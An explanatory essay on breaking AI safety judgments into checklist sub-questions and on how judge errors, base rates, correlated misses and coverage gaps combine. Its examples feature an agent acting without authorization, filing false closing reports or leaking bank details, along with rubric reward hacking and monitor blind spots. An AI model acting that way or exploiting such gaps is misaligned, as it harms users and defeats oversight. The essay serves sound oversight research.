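# How errors compound when a safety judgment is split into sub-questions

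## What it means to split a safety judgment into sub-questions

A safety judgment on an AI system is a decision about whether something the system wrote or did is acceptable, such as whether a chatbot's reply is harmless or whether a piece of autonomous work broke any rules. A person or a model can look at the whole case and make that judgment in one step. The alternative is to ask several simpler questions and derive the judgment from the answers. Some of those answers will be wrong, and how much a wrong answer affects the final judgment depends on how the answers are combined.

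Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that works autonomously towards a goal, calling tools, running in a loop and determining its own next step. The agent's log records its instructions, its messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Before the company relies on the month's payments, a second model reads the log and answers ten yes/no questions. Did the agent stay within what the user authorized? Did it confirm the account and the amount before each transfer? Did it use only the tools it was permitted to use? Did its closing report match what the tools returned? The other six questions are similar, and the company clears the log as safe only if all ten checks pass.

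Real evaluators look much like this. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) put five such questions to a model in *HINTBench*, a set of 596 agent runs for testing safety judges. The questions concern authorization, the limits of the available tools, evidence for factual claims, required procedure, and whether the agent kept track of what had already happened. An agent that books a hotel when the user only wanted a comparison fails on authorization. One that reports an email as sent after the mail tool returned an error fails to keep track of what happened. A run is safe only if it passes all five.

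### The terms

The final "safe" or "unsafe" is the verdict. Each of the ten questions is a sub-question, and a judge is the person or model that answers a sub-question or gives a verdict. Ordinary code can do some of this work. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes using code to check for violations visible in a tool's arguments or results, and a model as judge where the meaning of a request or action needs interpretation.

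A combination rule turns the answers into a verdict. The payment case uses the all-must-pass rule, a logical AND, so a single failed check marks the whole log as unsafe. Other rules count the passes, weight them or take a majority.

An overall judgment, which researchers call "holistic", uses no sub-questions. For example, one prompt in *ATBench* (2026), another collection of agent runs, has the model read a complete run and answer "safe" or "unsafe" based on whether the agent took any unsafe actions. The two approaches can overlap. Wang and colleagues place all five questions in one prompt and have the same model state the verdict, so the model also applies the combination rule. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) uses six yes/no questions about a chatbot's reply, one of which is an overall judgment of whether the reply is safe.

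A judge can err by rejecting something acceptable, which is a false alarm, or by accepting something unacceptable, which is a miss. Either error can occur on a single check or in the final verdict, and a check can be wrong while the verdict is right. Under the all-must-pass rule, a false alarm on any one check rejects a harmless log, so the risk of a wrong rejection grows with the number of checks. A miss on one check doesn't change the verdict if another check fails the same log.

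The more common terms "false positive" and "false negative" can be confusing because authors disagree about what counts as positive. Wang and colleagues treat "unsafe" as the positive class, so their false positives are false alarms. Ought (2020), a non-profit that studied how people judge arguments one step at a time, used "false positive" for a false claim that its procedure accepted as true, which is a miss.

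### Why people split judgments

A safety question can be too hard for a judge to answer whole. One reason is the length of the material. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions that the institute's tests generate thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages. Other questions are hard however short the material. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, gives "What are the risks of deploying this AI system?" as an example of a question on which people cannot easily give a model feedback. A judge who cannot answer the whole question may still be able to answer each of twenty smaller ones. This hope assumes that dividing the question reduces the difficulty, and that assumption deserves suspicion in every application. The difficulty may instead remain in full in one of the pieces, or move into the step that combines the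 answers.

A split judgment also leaves sub-answers that a person can audit. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) contrast *CheckEval*, their method for grading generated text with checklists, with scoring models that return only a label and a number, such as a 2 for naturalness. A supplier manager who sees "unsafe" next to a failed check on account confirmation can look at the transfer and see whether the account was confirmed. Dubois and colleagues advise having a judging model cite the passage it relies on, since such models sometimes report things that are not in the log.

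Auditing the written answers is less useful if they did not produce the verdict. A language model's stated reasoning can differ from what drove its conclusion. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) proposes a partial remedy in which the model answers each sub-question in a fresh context, without seeing the original question. This should reduce the effect of any bias about the final answer on the individual steps.

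Splitting a judgment into sub-questions can also increase agreement between judges. Lee and colleagues blame much of the disagreement among judging models on vague criteria combined with five-point scales. Two judges asked how well a sentence follows standard grammar may weigh different things, but they have little to disagree about when asked whether all the words are correctly spelled. Agreement matters because nobody can rely on a verdict that flips when the evaluator switches models. It doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since judges with the same blind spot will agree on the same wrong answer. The spelling question is also clearer partly because it covers less, and a sentence with perfect spelling can still be ungrammatical.

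### Four forms

A checklist is a list of yes/no sub-questions. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library for building and scoring checklists, represents one as a set $\{q_1, \ldots, q_n\}$ in which each question may carry a weight $w_i$ from 0 to 100. The simple score is the share of "yes" answers. The weighted score is the total weight of the questions answered "yes" divided by the total weight of all questions. If the payment log fails only the authorization check out of ten checks, its simple score is 9/10, or 0.9. If that check has a weight of 100 and the others have 10 each, the weighted score is 90/190, or about 0.47. Someone must decide which scores count as safe before either score can give a verdict. People or models can write the list, once for all cases or separately for each, but they write it before the judging starts. The judge may receive the questions together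 or one per call.

A rubric is a set of criteria for scoring a response, often with weights or graded levels. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes "analytic" rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, from "atomic" ones, which reduce every criterion to a yes/no proposition. A checklist is an atomic rubric in this sense. Graded levels are useful when intermediate cases matter. Dubois and colleagues used four categories to judge whether agents had refused a task, including one for agents that balked and then made real progress, and another for agents that avoided the work without ever saying no. Rubrics can take a lot of work to write. Chen and colleagues cite HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 dialogues, or nearly ten per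 dialogue. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), a model drafts a separate safety rubric for every prompt, and a second pass checks and repairs the draft.

Factored cognition breaks a large question into many small tasks for people or models who see little beyond their own piece. Ought's *Factored Cognition* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes to answer a question and may delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each by their own clocks. If each copy can delegate to 100 more, there are 10,000 copies two layers down. In a 2018 talk, Ought described a working version in which the person facing a question writes sub-questions, and each goes to a different person in an isolated workspace, who may split it again. This produces a tree of questions that nobody planned in advance. The method appeals for safety because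 a bad outcome would have to come from a sequence of steps that people endorsed, though Ought called this "far from a guarantee". Models can fill the same roles. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025), the prompt for the model that splits the problem states that its workers will see neither the original problem nor one another's parts, so each part must include all the information needed to solve it.

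Debate leaves the choice of what to examine to two opponents. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, after which a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's errors. Some versions are explicitly recursive, in that a debater supports an answer with sub-claims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and the argument moves down to that sub-claim. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) instead reports on free-text debates, in which the debaters quote evidence and the judge can interject. In both kinds of debate, a debater who may be dishonest helps decide what the judge examines.

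| Form | Who writes the sub-questions | Fixed before judging? | What each judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | The evaluator's designer, or a model | Yes, for all cases or for one | Usually the whole case |
| Rubric | Experts, a model, or both | Usually | Usually the whole case |
| Factored cognition | Whoever is working on the question above | No, the tree grows during the work | One sub-question and the material that comes with it |
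| Debate | The debaters, through their claims and challenges | No | Usually the whole debate, though not always the evidence behind it |

The last column involves a tradeoff between connecting distant details and not missing individual ones. A judge with the whole log can connect a remark on page 3 with a payment on page 40 but may overlook both, while a judge with only one page has less to overlook but cannot make the connection. Dubois and colleagues note that the right amount of context depends on the question, since a tool timeout is visible in a single tool call but detecting an inconsistency across a conversation requires the conversation.

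### Where error enters

Someone buying a used car with an inspection list can go wrong in three places. The most obvious is a wrong answer, as when the mechanic says the brakes are sound but the pads are worn through. In the payment case, the judge finds a confirmation in the log and doesn't notice that it belonged to a different supplier. Even a short list can leave room for many wrong answers, because each question may have to be answered many times. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, a run is unsafe if even one executed action violates a criterion, so every criterion applies to every relevant action. The runs in *HINTBench* average 24 steps, so asking five questions about each step would require 120 judgments for one verdict.

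The buyer can also get a correct answer to every question and still buy a bad car, because the list covers brakes, tyres and lights but not whether the floor has rusted through. This is a coverage gap, a way of being unsafe that the sub-questions leave out. If the agent had paid every invoice correctly and then emailed the suppliers' bank details to a stranger, ten checks on payments would all pass.

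Sub-questions can also fail to settle the verdict in less obvious ways. Splitting may remove the context needed to understand a piece. In Ought's experiment with human judges, the words "kids" and "brats" in a film review seemed to support the claim that the characters were high-school students, although the rest of the review suggested that they were older. A judge who saw only the quotes could reason well and still reach the wrong answer. A list can also include requirements that a reply doesn't need to meet to be safe. The six questions in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* include one on whether the reply is helpful. Under an all-must-pass rule, a curt refusal to help with a crime could be judged unsafe just because it is unhelpful.

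Finally, the rule for combining the answers can be bad even when the questions and answers are good. If the buyer accepts any car that passes nine of ten checks, he may buy one without working brakes. Requiring every check to pass would prevent that, but it would also reject a sound car over a dead reading lamp if the lamp were on the list. Weighting the checks by importance helps up to a point. Chen and colleagues note that simple weighted sums treat criteria as independent when some of them presuppose others. For example, an agent that carefully confirms the account number for a payment nobody authorized should get no credit for confirming it.

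The right fix for an error depends on its source. If a question is missing, neither a stronger judge nor a different combination rule can recover the information it would have provided. Tracing a bad verdict to its source is fairly easy with ten written answers and a log to check them against, but it can be very hard in a long argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes debates in which a claim breaks down into sub-claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Everyone may know that it contains a flaw, but nobody can show the judge which sub-question has the wrong answer.

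## How errors add up when every check must pass

The payment company clears a log only when all ten checks pass. To estimate how often this rule gives the wrong result, a designer needs two numbers for each check. The false-alarm rate, α, is the probability that the check fails a log that meets its requirement. The miss rate, β, is the probability that it passes a log that violates its requirement. For now, we assume that all the checks have the same α and β and that they err independently, so an error on one check doesn't change the probability of an error on another.

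A safe log meets all $n$ requirements. Each check passes it with probability $1-\alpha$, so all of them pass it with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. The probability that the rule wrongly flags it is therefore

$$1-(1-\alpha)^n.$$

An unsafe log violates some number $k$ of the requirements. It gets through only if the judge misses all $k$ violations, which has probability $\beta^k$, and also raises no false alarm on the other $n-k$ checks. The probability that the rule wrongly clears it is

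$$\beta^k(1-\alpha)^{n-k}.$$

If α = 5% and β = 10%, a rule with ten checks flags $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%, of safe logs, even though each check is right about 95% of them. A log with one violation passes with probability $0.1\times0.95^9$, or about 6%. With two violations, the probability is 0.7%.

False alarms become more likely as the list of checks gets longer, but the chance of a miss depends only on the few checks that should have failed. If the agent paid the wrong account, adding a question about permitted tools doesn't help the judge notice the payment, and the judge might wrongly flag harmless tool use.

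The 6% also makes the rule look slightly better than it is. The check that should catch the violation misses it 10% of the time, and the total is lower only because some of those logs fail a different check by mistake. Out of 100 logs with one violation, the rule flags about four only because of such a mistake. A reviewer who opens one of them will find a harmless tool call under the failed check and may well clear the log. These mistakes are also the only protection against a coverage gap. If no question covers the violation, then $k=0$ and the rule clears the unsafe log 60% of the time, the same as a safe one.

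| Checks | Safe logs flagged | Logs with one violation cleared | α needed to flag only 5% of safe logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 40% | 6.3% | 0.51% |
| 20 | 64% | 3.8% | 0.26% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.8% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.06% | 0.05% |

At 100 checks the rule lets almost no violation through, but only because it lets almost nothing through.

In these formulas, $n$ is the number of judgments, not the number of questions. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines a monitor's false-alarm risk as the probability that it raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence, so every step counts as another check. Checking an average *HINTBench* run step by step takes 120 judgments. If each had a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the rule would flag 45% of safe runs.

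*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks, helps test whether rates like 5% and 10% are realistic. It compares a model's pass/fail grades with those of human experts. The model failed 2.1% of the criteria that the experts had passed and passed 7.1% of those they had failed. These are good rates, but the tasks have 71 criteria each on average. If the errors were independent, the model would fail a perfect piece of work on at least one criterion 78% of the time. Singh and colleagues chose not to report how often a model passes every criterion, calling that measure "brittle". Their error rates come from the more heavily weighted criteria for spreadsheets and reports, so the rates for a safety checklist could be better or worse.

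The same multiplication can make a classifier's score understate how often its overall verdicts are right. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a test that gives a safety classifier several policies at once and credits it only if it is right about all of them. A classifier that is right 95% of the time on each of ten policies, independently, would score about 60%. Some of its errors would not change an overall verdict that requires every policy check to pass.

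### When unsafe cases are rare

The probability that a flagged log is unsafe depends on both error rates and on the base rate, the share of all logs that are unsafe. Suppose the company has 10,000 logs and 1% of them are unsafe, each with one violation. The rule flags about 94 of the 100 unsafe logs and about 3,970 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 2.3% of the flagged logs are unsafe, so reviewers will read about 42 safe logs for every unsafe one. Of the roughly 5,930 logs that the rule clears, about six are unsafe, which is 0.1%.

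In general, if $f$ is the base rate, $D$ the probability that the rule flags an unsafe log and $F$ the probability that it flags a safe one, the share of flagged logs that are unsafe is

$$\frac{fD}{fD+(1-f)F}.$$

Medical statisticians call this the positive predictive value. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, show that it rises with the base rate, and that false positives are the main source of error when a disease is rare. The ten checks behave the same way:

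| Logs that are unsafe | Flagged logs that are unsafe | Cleared logs that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 21% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 70% | 9.5% |

At a base rate of 1%, a "safe" verdict cuts the chance of a violation about tenfold, but an "unsafe" verdict only raises it to 2.3%. The last row shows why benchmark results can mislead. Seven in ten flags are correct on a test set in which half the cases are unsafe, but most of the same evaluator's flags will be wrong in a deployment where violations are rare.

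### How accurate each check has to be

A designer can also start from the total error rate that the company will tolerate. To flag no more than a fraction $A$ of safe logs, each check may have a false-alarm rate of at most

$$\alpha = 1-(1-A)^{1/n}.$$

To keep the total error rate on safe logs at 5%, each check can err on about 0.5% of them if there are ten checks, and on about 0.05% if there are 100. An average task in *MKA* has 71 criteria, so each would need an error rate of about 0.07%, roughly a thirtieth of the rate Singh and colleagues measured.

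Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem. A researcher who tests 20 useless drugs, with a 5% chance of a false positive on each, has a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to work. The probability of at least one false positive is the family-wise error rate, and the formula for α above is the Šidák correction for it. The Bonferroni correction is simpler. It divides the total error rate by the number of tests, which gives 0.5% for ten checks. Leong (2026) notes in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that the Šidák level is valid when the tests are independent, while Bonferroni is valid under any dependence. Since 0.51% and 0.5% are so close, there is little reason not to use Bonferroni.

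The Bonferroni correction also allows different false-alarm rates for different questions. If code answers six of the ten questions with practically no false alarms, the four left to a model can each have a rate of 1.25%, and the total will still be at most 5%.

The analogy with statistics fails when someone has to achieve these rates. A researcher can demand stronger evidence by lowering the significance threshold, and if the test's assumptions hold, the false-positive rate falls to the chosen level. A model that answers yes or no has no such threshold. The designer can reword the question or tell the judge to fail a log only on clear evidence, but must then measure how α changed, which takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a check's false-alarm rate is below 0.5%, one needs about 600 logs known to meet its requirement, with no false alarms among them. For 0.05%, one needs about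 6,000.

A judge that flags violations less readily will probably miss more of them. Suppose the company lowers α to 0.5% and β stays at 10%. The rule then flags 4.9% of safe logs and clears 9.6% of those with one violation. At a base rate of 1%, about 16% of flagged logs are unsafe, up from 2.3%. If the stricter instruction raises β to 30%, the rule clears 29% of the logs with one violation. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed violation does compared with a few thousand unnecessary reviews.

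The designer should also measure the rates with the whole list of questions in the prompt. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested the product formula on a related problem, predicting how often a model follows ten instructions at once. Multiplying success rates measured with each instruction on its own gave predictions that were off by 34 percentage points on average. With rates measured while the other nine instructions were present, the error was 2 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, kept its lines of code within a length limit 99% of the time when that was the only style instruction, but 20% of the time alongside five others. Following instructions is different from judging logs, but a judge with ten questions in one prompt could plausibly show a similar drop. It is encouraging that assuming independence, which looks like the most doubtful assumption,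 added so little error in this test.

### The comparison with medical tests

Doctors also combine yes/no answers that are sometimes wrong. Under one rule, a single positive test is enough for a positive diagnosis. Böttcher and colleagues call this OR aggregation, and others call it "believe the positive". It is the same as the all-must-pass rule if "positive" means "unsafe". Böttcher and colleagues' formula for false positives matches the one for false alarms above, but their formula for misses gives a much lower rate because all their tests look for the same disease ($k=n$ in the terms used here). In their example, three antigen tests for COVID-19 each miss between 25% and 32% of infections. Together the three miss only 2.5%, while the false-positive rate rises to 1.3%.

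Requiring every check to pass reduces misses only where the questions overlap. If ten questions cover ten different violations, and a case usually contains at most one of them, then usually only one question can catch it. A designer worried about missing authorization violations should ask about authorization a second time, in a different way, and accept the extra false alarms, because a new question about something else won't reduce those misses.

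Requiring every test to pass can cause a great many false alarms when the individual tests are weak. *Preoperative evaluation of solitary pulmonary nodules and adenocarcinoma invasiveness* reports that three tests for cancer in lung nodules correctly cleared 63%, 58% and 79% of the benign ones. When one positive result was enough to flag a nodule, the combination detected 98.8% of the cancers but cleared only 9.5% of the benign nodules. If the tests' errors were independent, the combination would have cleared 29%, which the wide confidence interval of 1.7% to 31.8% does not rule out.

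Doing the tests one after another doesn't change these numbers. Böttcher and colleagues point out that the order affects only how many tests are needed, since the tester can stop at the first positive. In the payment case, stopping at the first failed check would save an average of about two of the ten checks per safe log, but whoever reviews the failures would have an incomplete record.

In medicine, however, testing "in series" often means that a patient counts as positive only if both tests are positive. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes the usual procedure for HIV, in which a sensitive first test picks out everyone who might be infected and a more specific second test confirms the diagnosis. This reverses the all-must-pass rule, reducing false alarms but increasing misses. The company could add such a step after its checklist. Suppose a person rereads the 4,066 flagged logs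 and, independently of the first judge's errors, confirms 90% of the unsafe ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the safe ones. About 84 unsafe and 199 safe logs remain, so 30% of the confirmed flags are correct, up from 2.3%. But 16 of the 100 unsafe logs now get through, compared with six before.

### When errors are not independent

So far the results have assumed independence, and a checklist gives many reasons to doubt it, especially if one model answers every question. Without that assumption, the per-check rates only fix a range. For false alarms on a safe log, with $\alpha_i$ as the rate of check $i$, the range is

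$$\max_i \alpha_i \;\le\; P(\text{flagged}) \;\le\; \min\Bigl(1,\ \sum_i \alpha_i\Bigr).$$

Böttcher and colleagues give this as one of the Boole–Fréchet inequalities, which are the tightest bounds available to someone who knows only the individual rates. For the ten checks they are wide:

| | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe logs flagged | 5% | 40% | 50% |
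| Logs with one violation cleared | 0% | 6.3% | 10% |
| Logs with two violations cleared | 0% | 0.7% | 10% |

If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of safe logs, they produce an average of half a false alarm per safe log, whether or not their errors are related. The share of safe logs flagged depends on how much those errors overlap. If all ten checks fail the same safe logs, perhaps because the judge misreads one supplier's invoice format, the rule flags only 5% of safe logs. If no two checks fail the same safe log, it flags 50%. This could happen if each question had its own kind of difficult case, such as foreign currencies for the check on amounts and shared accounts for the check on authorization. If the errors are independent, the rule flags about 40%, which is close to the upper end because rare, independent errors seldom coincide.

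For a log with one violation, the rule's miss rate is at most β. It equals β when the other nine checks never raise a false alarm on a log whose violation the judge has missed. A judge that skims a long log and passes everything would behave like this. The miss rate is zero if every missed violation comes with a false alarm on some other check. This happens when the judge notices that something is wrong but records it under the wrong question.

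The row for two violations shows the more serious danger. If two questions cover the same incident, independence makes it very unlikely that the judge will miss both violations. But if the judge relies on the agent's closing report, a false report may mislead it about both the authorization and the account number. If the two misses always coincide, the second question adds no protection and the rate goes back to 10%, about fifteen times what independence predicts.

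Positive correlation therefore helps when it is between false alarms and hurts when it is between misses. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, state the same result for two medical tests under the OR rule. They also describe the opposite extreme, in which the two tests always disagree. One test is then always positive, so every sick patient is detected, but every healthy person also gets a positive diagnosis.

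*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) combined pairs of safety monitors, each set to flag 1% of harmless requests. One pair together flagged 1.8%. The combined share could range from 1% to 2%, and would be 1.99% if the monitors' errors were independent. Böttcher and colleagues looked at nine antibody tests in pairs. On average, both tests detected an infection 1.42 times as often as expected under independence. For two tests that each detect 60% of infections, this factor would raise the share that both miss from 16% to 31%, so the second test would be much less useful than expected under independence. Among uninfected people, both tests were correctly negative 0.99 times as often as expected, but false-positive rates of 5% or less would keep this factor close to 1 even if the errors were dependent.

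Errors also coincide when one question builds on another. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) warns that if criteria are not logically independent, one early error spreads to later criteria and multiplies the penalty. A judge that misreads a supplier's name may fail the log on the authorization, account and closing-report checks. A score that counts passes would lose three points for this, but the all-must-pass rule rejects the log whether one check fails or three. *Sanzaru* (2026) reports a similar effect in a benchmark where teams cut wires with the help of a manual. Teams succeeded 79% of the time when one cut was enough. If cuts were independent, teams would make all five cuts correctly 31% of the time, but they did so 52% of the time, because a team that had worked out how to communicate for the first cut could use the same method for the rest.

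With the same α and β for every check and the same 1% base rate, the share of flagged logs that are really unsafe could be anywhere from about 2% to 17%, depending only on how the errors overlap. The company can't narrow this range using the per-check rates, but it can by running the complete checklist on logs already known to be safe. If the checklist's total false-alarm rate is near 40%, 400 such logs would be enough to estimate it to within about five percentage points, without assuming anything about independence.

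## Writing sub-questions that cover the whole judgment

The error rates above cover wrong answers to sub-questions, but a verdict can be wrong even when every answer is right. The list may omit a question that the judgment depends on, or the split may have removed context that a question needs. Actions that are acceptable one at a time may be harmful together, which a question about any single action won't reveal.

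A coverage gap puts a floor under the miss rate. Let $g$ be the share of unsafe logs whose only violation is one that no sub-question covers. The all-must-pass rule clears these logs as often as it clears safe ones. If each of the other unsafe logs violates one requirement, the rule's total miss rate is

$$g(1-\alpha)^n+(1-g)\,\beta(1-\alpha)^{n-1}.$$

Suppose the ten payment checks leave 10% of unsafe logs uncovered:

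| False-alarm rate per check (α) | Miss rate per check (β) | Safe logs flagged | Unsafe logs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 40% | 11.7% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 4.9% | 10.4% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Even a judge that answers every sub-question correctly clears one unsafe log in ten. The second row looks worse than the first because a more accurate judge accidentally rejects fewer logs with violations that no sub-question covers. The company can't determine $g$ from its own records, because a log with an uncovered violation looks like any other log that passed every sub-question.

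### What lists tend to leave out

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* how much a list of criteria can miss when a model is trained to satisfy it. They trained a small language model on medical questions, rewarding it for meeting criteria written for each question. Three frontier models then compared its answers with the original model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they saw the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by about one point after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9.

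The likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. A writer can list the facts a good answer should include, but can't list every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this explanation by changing the weights, so the link remains a correlation. It is still a concern for safety checklists, because most safety requirements are prohibitions. The damage should be smaller when the agent isn't trained to satisfy the checklist, because training then doesn't push its failures towards areas the checklist doesn't cover.

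Chen and colleagues describe a proof that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some true objective with which the resulting scores have no correlation. No single checklist can therefore work for every objective, which is a reason to write a new list for each kind of task. A list written for one payment agent may still work for that agent.

Models do not yet write such lists reliably. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had judges choose the better of two responses in 1,147 difficult pairs. The judges were about 27 points more accurate with criteria written by people than with criteria they wrote themselves. The gap is even wider on safety. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that three judges using their own criteria chose correctly on 49% to 51% of the safety pairs, no better than chance, against 92.5% with human criteria. Its own method for generating criteria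 came within 0.3 points of the human ones overall but reached only 83.8% on safety, where people were better at specifying when to refuse and which caveats matter. There are only about 80 safety pairs, so the safety gap between this method and human criteria is about seven pairs. In *RUBAS* (2026), which concerns the safety of agents, model-written rubrics mostly gave higher scores than a version revised by people. If that leniency is unwarranted, it will cause misses.

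### What to split

An evaluator can check the payment agent's closing report against the log by going through the report claim by claim or the log event by event. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured how much this choice matters in question answering. The judge sees a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labels the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported. A candidate that leaves out part of the reference counts as partially supported.

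Zhang compared four designs, each using a single call to the judge. In the first, the judge splits the candidate into claims and checks each against the reference. In the second, the judge uses an overall rubric that mentions correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, and is told not to list claims. In the third, the judge splits the reference and checks whether the candidate covers each part. The fourth combines the first and third. Zhang tested all four designs with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite as judges, and the first two with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

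The test used 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two candidates per question. One candidate was always a word-for-word copy of the reference. For TruthfulQA, which collects popular misconceptions, the other was a wrong answer. For ASQA, whose questions are ambiguous and have several answers, and QAMPARI, whose answers are lists, it contained only the first half of the reference's answers. The table gives the range of accuracy across judges, in percent:

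| What the judge splits | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate | 96.3–97.8 | 55.0–77.8 | 92.8–97.5 |
| Nothing (overall rubric) | 93.0–97.0 | 69.8–85.0 | 99.3–99.8 |
| The reference | 95.5–98.5 | 86.8–97.5 | 99.5–99.8 |
| Both | 96.8–98.0 | 75.5–90.0 | 98.3–99.3 |

On ASQA, splitting the candidate scored 7.25 to 15.5 points below the overall rubric with every judge. One question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives July 1923 for the bridge and October 1928 for its arch, but the candidate gives only the first date. When Opus split the candidate, it found that claim confirmed and answered "supported". This method checks only the claims the candidate makes, so it misses what the answer leaves out. A judge that called every ASQA candidate supported would score 50%, so the lowest scores in the table are nearly worthless. GPT-4.1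 recognized 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the candidate, 46.5% with the overall rubric and 87% when it split the reference.

Splitting the reference scored 12.5 to 21.3 points higher than the overall rubric on ASQA and used 28–29% more tokens. Asking for completeness did not have the same effect. On 50 ASQA candidates, a reworded prompt that told Opus to split the candidate and judge its "factual accuracy and completeness" still scored 78%, while three versions of the overall rubric scored 88% to 94%. Telling the judge to look for omissions seems not to be enough without a list of what the answer should contain. Splitting both answers was less accurate than splitting the reference alone, perhaps because a long list of confirmed claims makes the judge more likely to answer "supported".

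QAMPARI shows the same weakness in a milder form, probably because a missing list item is easier to notice. The overall rubric was already almost perfect on QAMPARI, and splitting the reference used 63–69% more tokens for no real gain. On TruthfulQA, splitting the candidate worked better than the overall rubric, though the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four judges. TruthfulQA's wrong answers contradict the reference, and checking each claim is a good way to find a contradiction. In one example, the reference was that the side of the road you drive on depends on the country, and the candidate was that you have to drive on the right. Opus rated the candidate unsupported after splitting it, but partially supported under the overall rubric.

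These labels favour splitting the reference, because Zhang made the incomplete candidates by cutting half of the reference's answers, and a judge that splits the reference checks for almost exactly that. Zhang also labelled 60 candidates by hand and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine, all of them incomplete ASQA answers that seemed correct enough to count as supported. One gave the date on which the states ratified the 13th Amendment but not the date on which Congress passed it. Under the hand labels, the order reversed for all three judges tested. Splitting the candidate came first with 54 or 55 correct, and splitting the reference came last with 50 to 52. One person's labels on nine answers can't settle which design is better, but they show that the ranking depends on whether an omission counts as an error.

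A test on model-written answers supports the same conclusion. Judges that split the reference accepted only 19% to 36% of the full answers, often because a fluent answer left out part of the reference. However, the test's labels are poor, because nobody had checked that the full answers were complete, and 25 of the 100 supposedly shortened answers were the full text with an extra full stop.

For the payment agent, an omission usually counts. If the closing report lists fourteen correct payments and leaves out a fifteenth, every claim in it is true, so checking the claims would miss the omission. The evaluator should split the log into payments and ask whether the report mentions each one. It should also split the report, preferably in a separate call, to catch any payment that the report claims but the log doesn't contain.

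### How fine to split

When a question contains two requirements, a judge may answer yes even though only one is met. Mahmoud and colleagues examined about 53,000 cases in which the judge used for training had credited a criterion and three stronger judges had all rejected it. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. The payment checklist has this fault because it combines two requirements in whether the agent confirmed "the account and the amount". *From Structure to Validity* (2026) provides a useful test: a criterion is small enough if it contains exactly one requirement that can fail on its own.

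Going further than that can reduce accuracy. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) studied fact-checking systems that split a text into claims, look up evidence for each, check the claims and combine the scores. On single sentences from Wikipedia, splitting each sentence into about four claims raised a weak checker's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported texts) from 54.8% to 56.9%. The same splitting lowered a stronger checker's balanced accuracy from 80.0% to 71.1%.

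Hu and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff. Let $A(k)$ be a checker's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$. Splitting reduces the complexity from $k_o$ to $k_d$, but the split itself may go wrong, with probability $E_d$, and the repeated searches may bring in misleading evidence, with probability $E_r$. A single search for the whole text has a smaller error probability $e_r$. Splitting helps if

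$$A(k_d)(1-E_d)(1-E_r) > A(k_o)(1-e_r).$$

Suppose the two errors from splitting remove a combined 15% of a checker's accuracy, while a single search removes 5%. A weak checker whose accuracy rises from 60% to 80% on simpler claims improves overall, from 57% to 68%. A strong checker whose accuracy rises from 90% to 95% gets worse overall, falling from 85.5% to about 81%. Hu and colleagues did not measure the error terms, so the formula explains their results but does not predict anyone else's.

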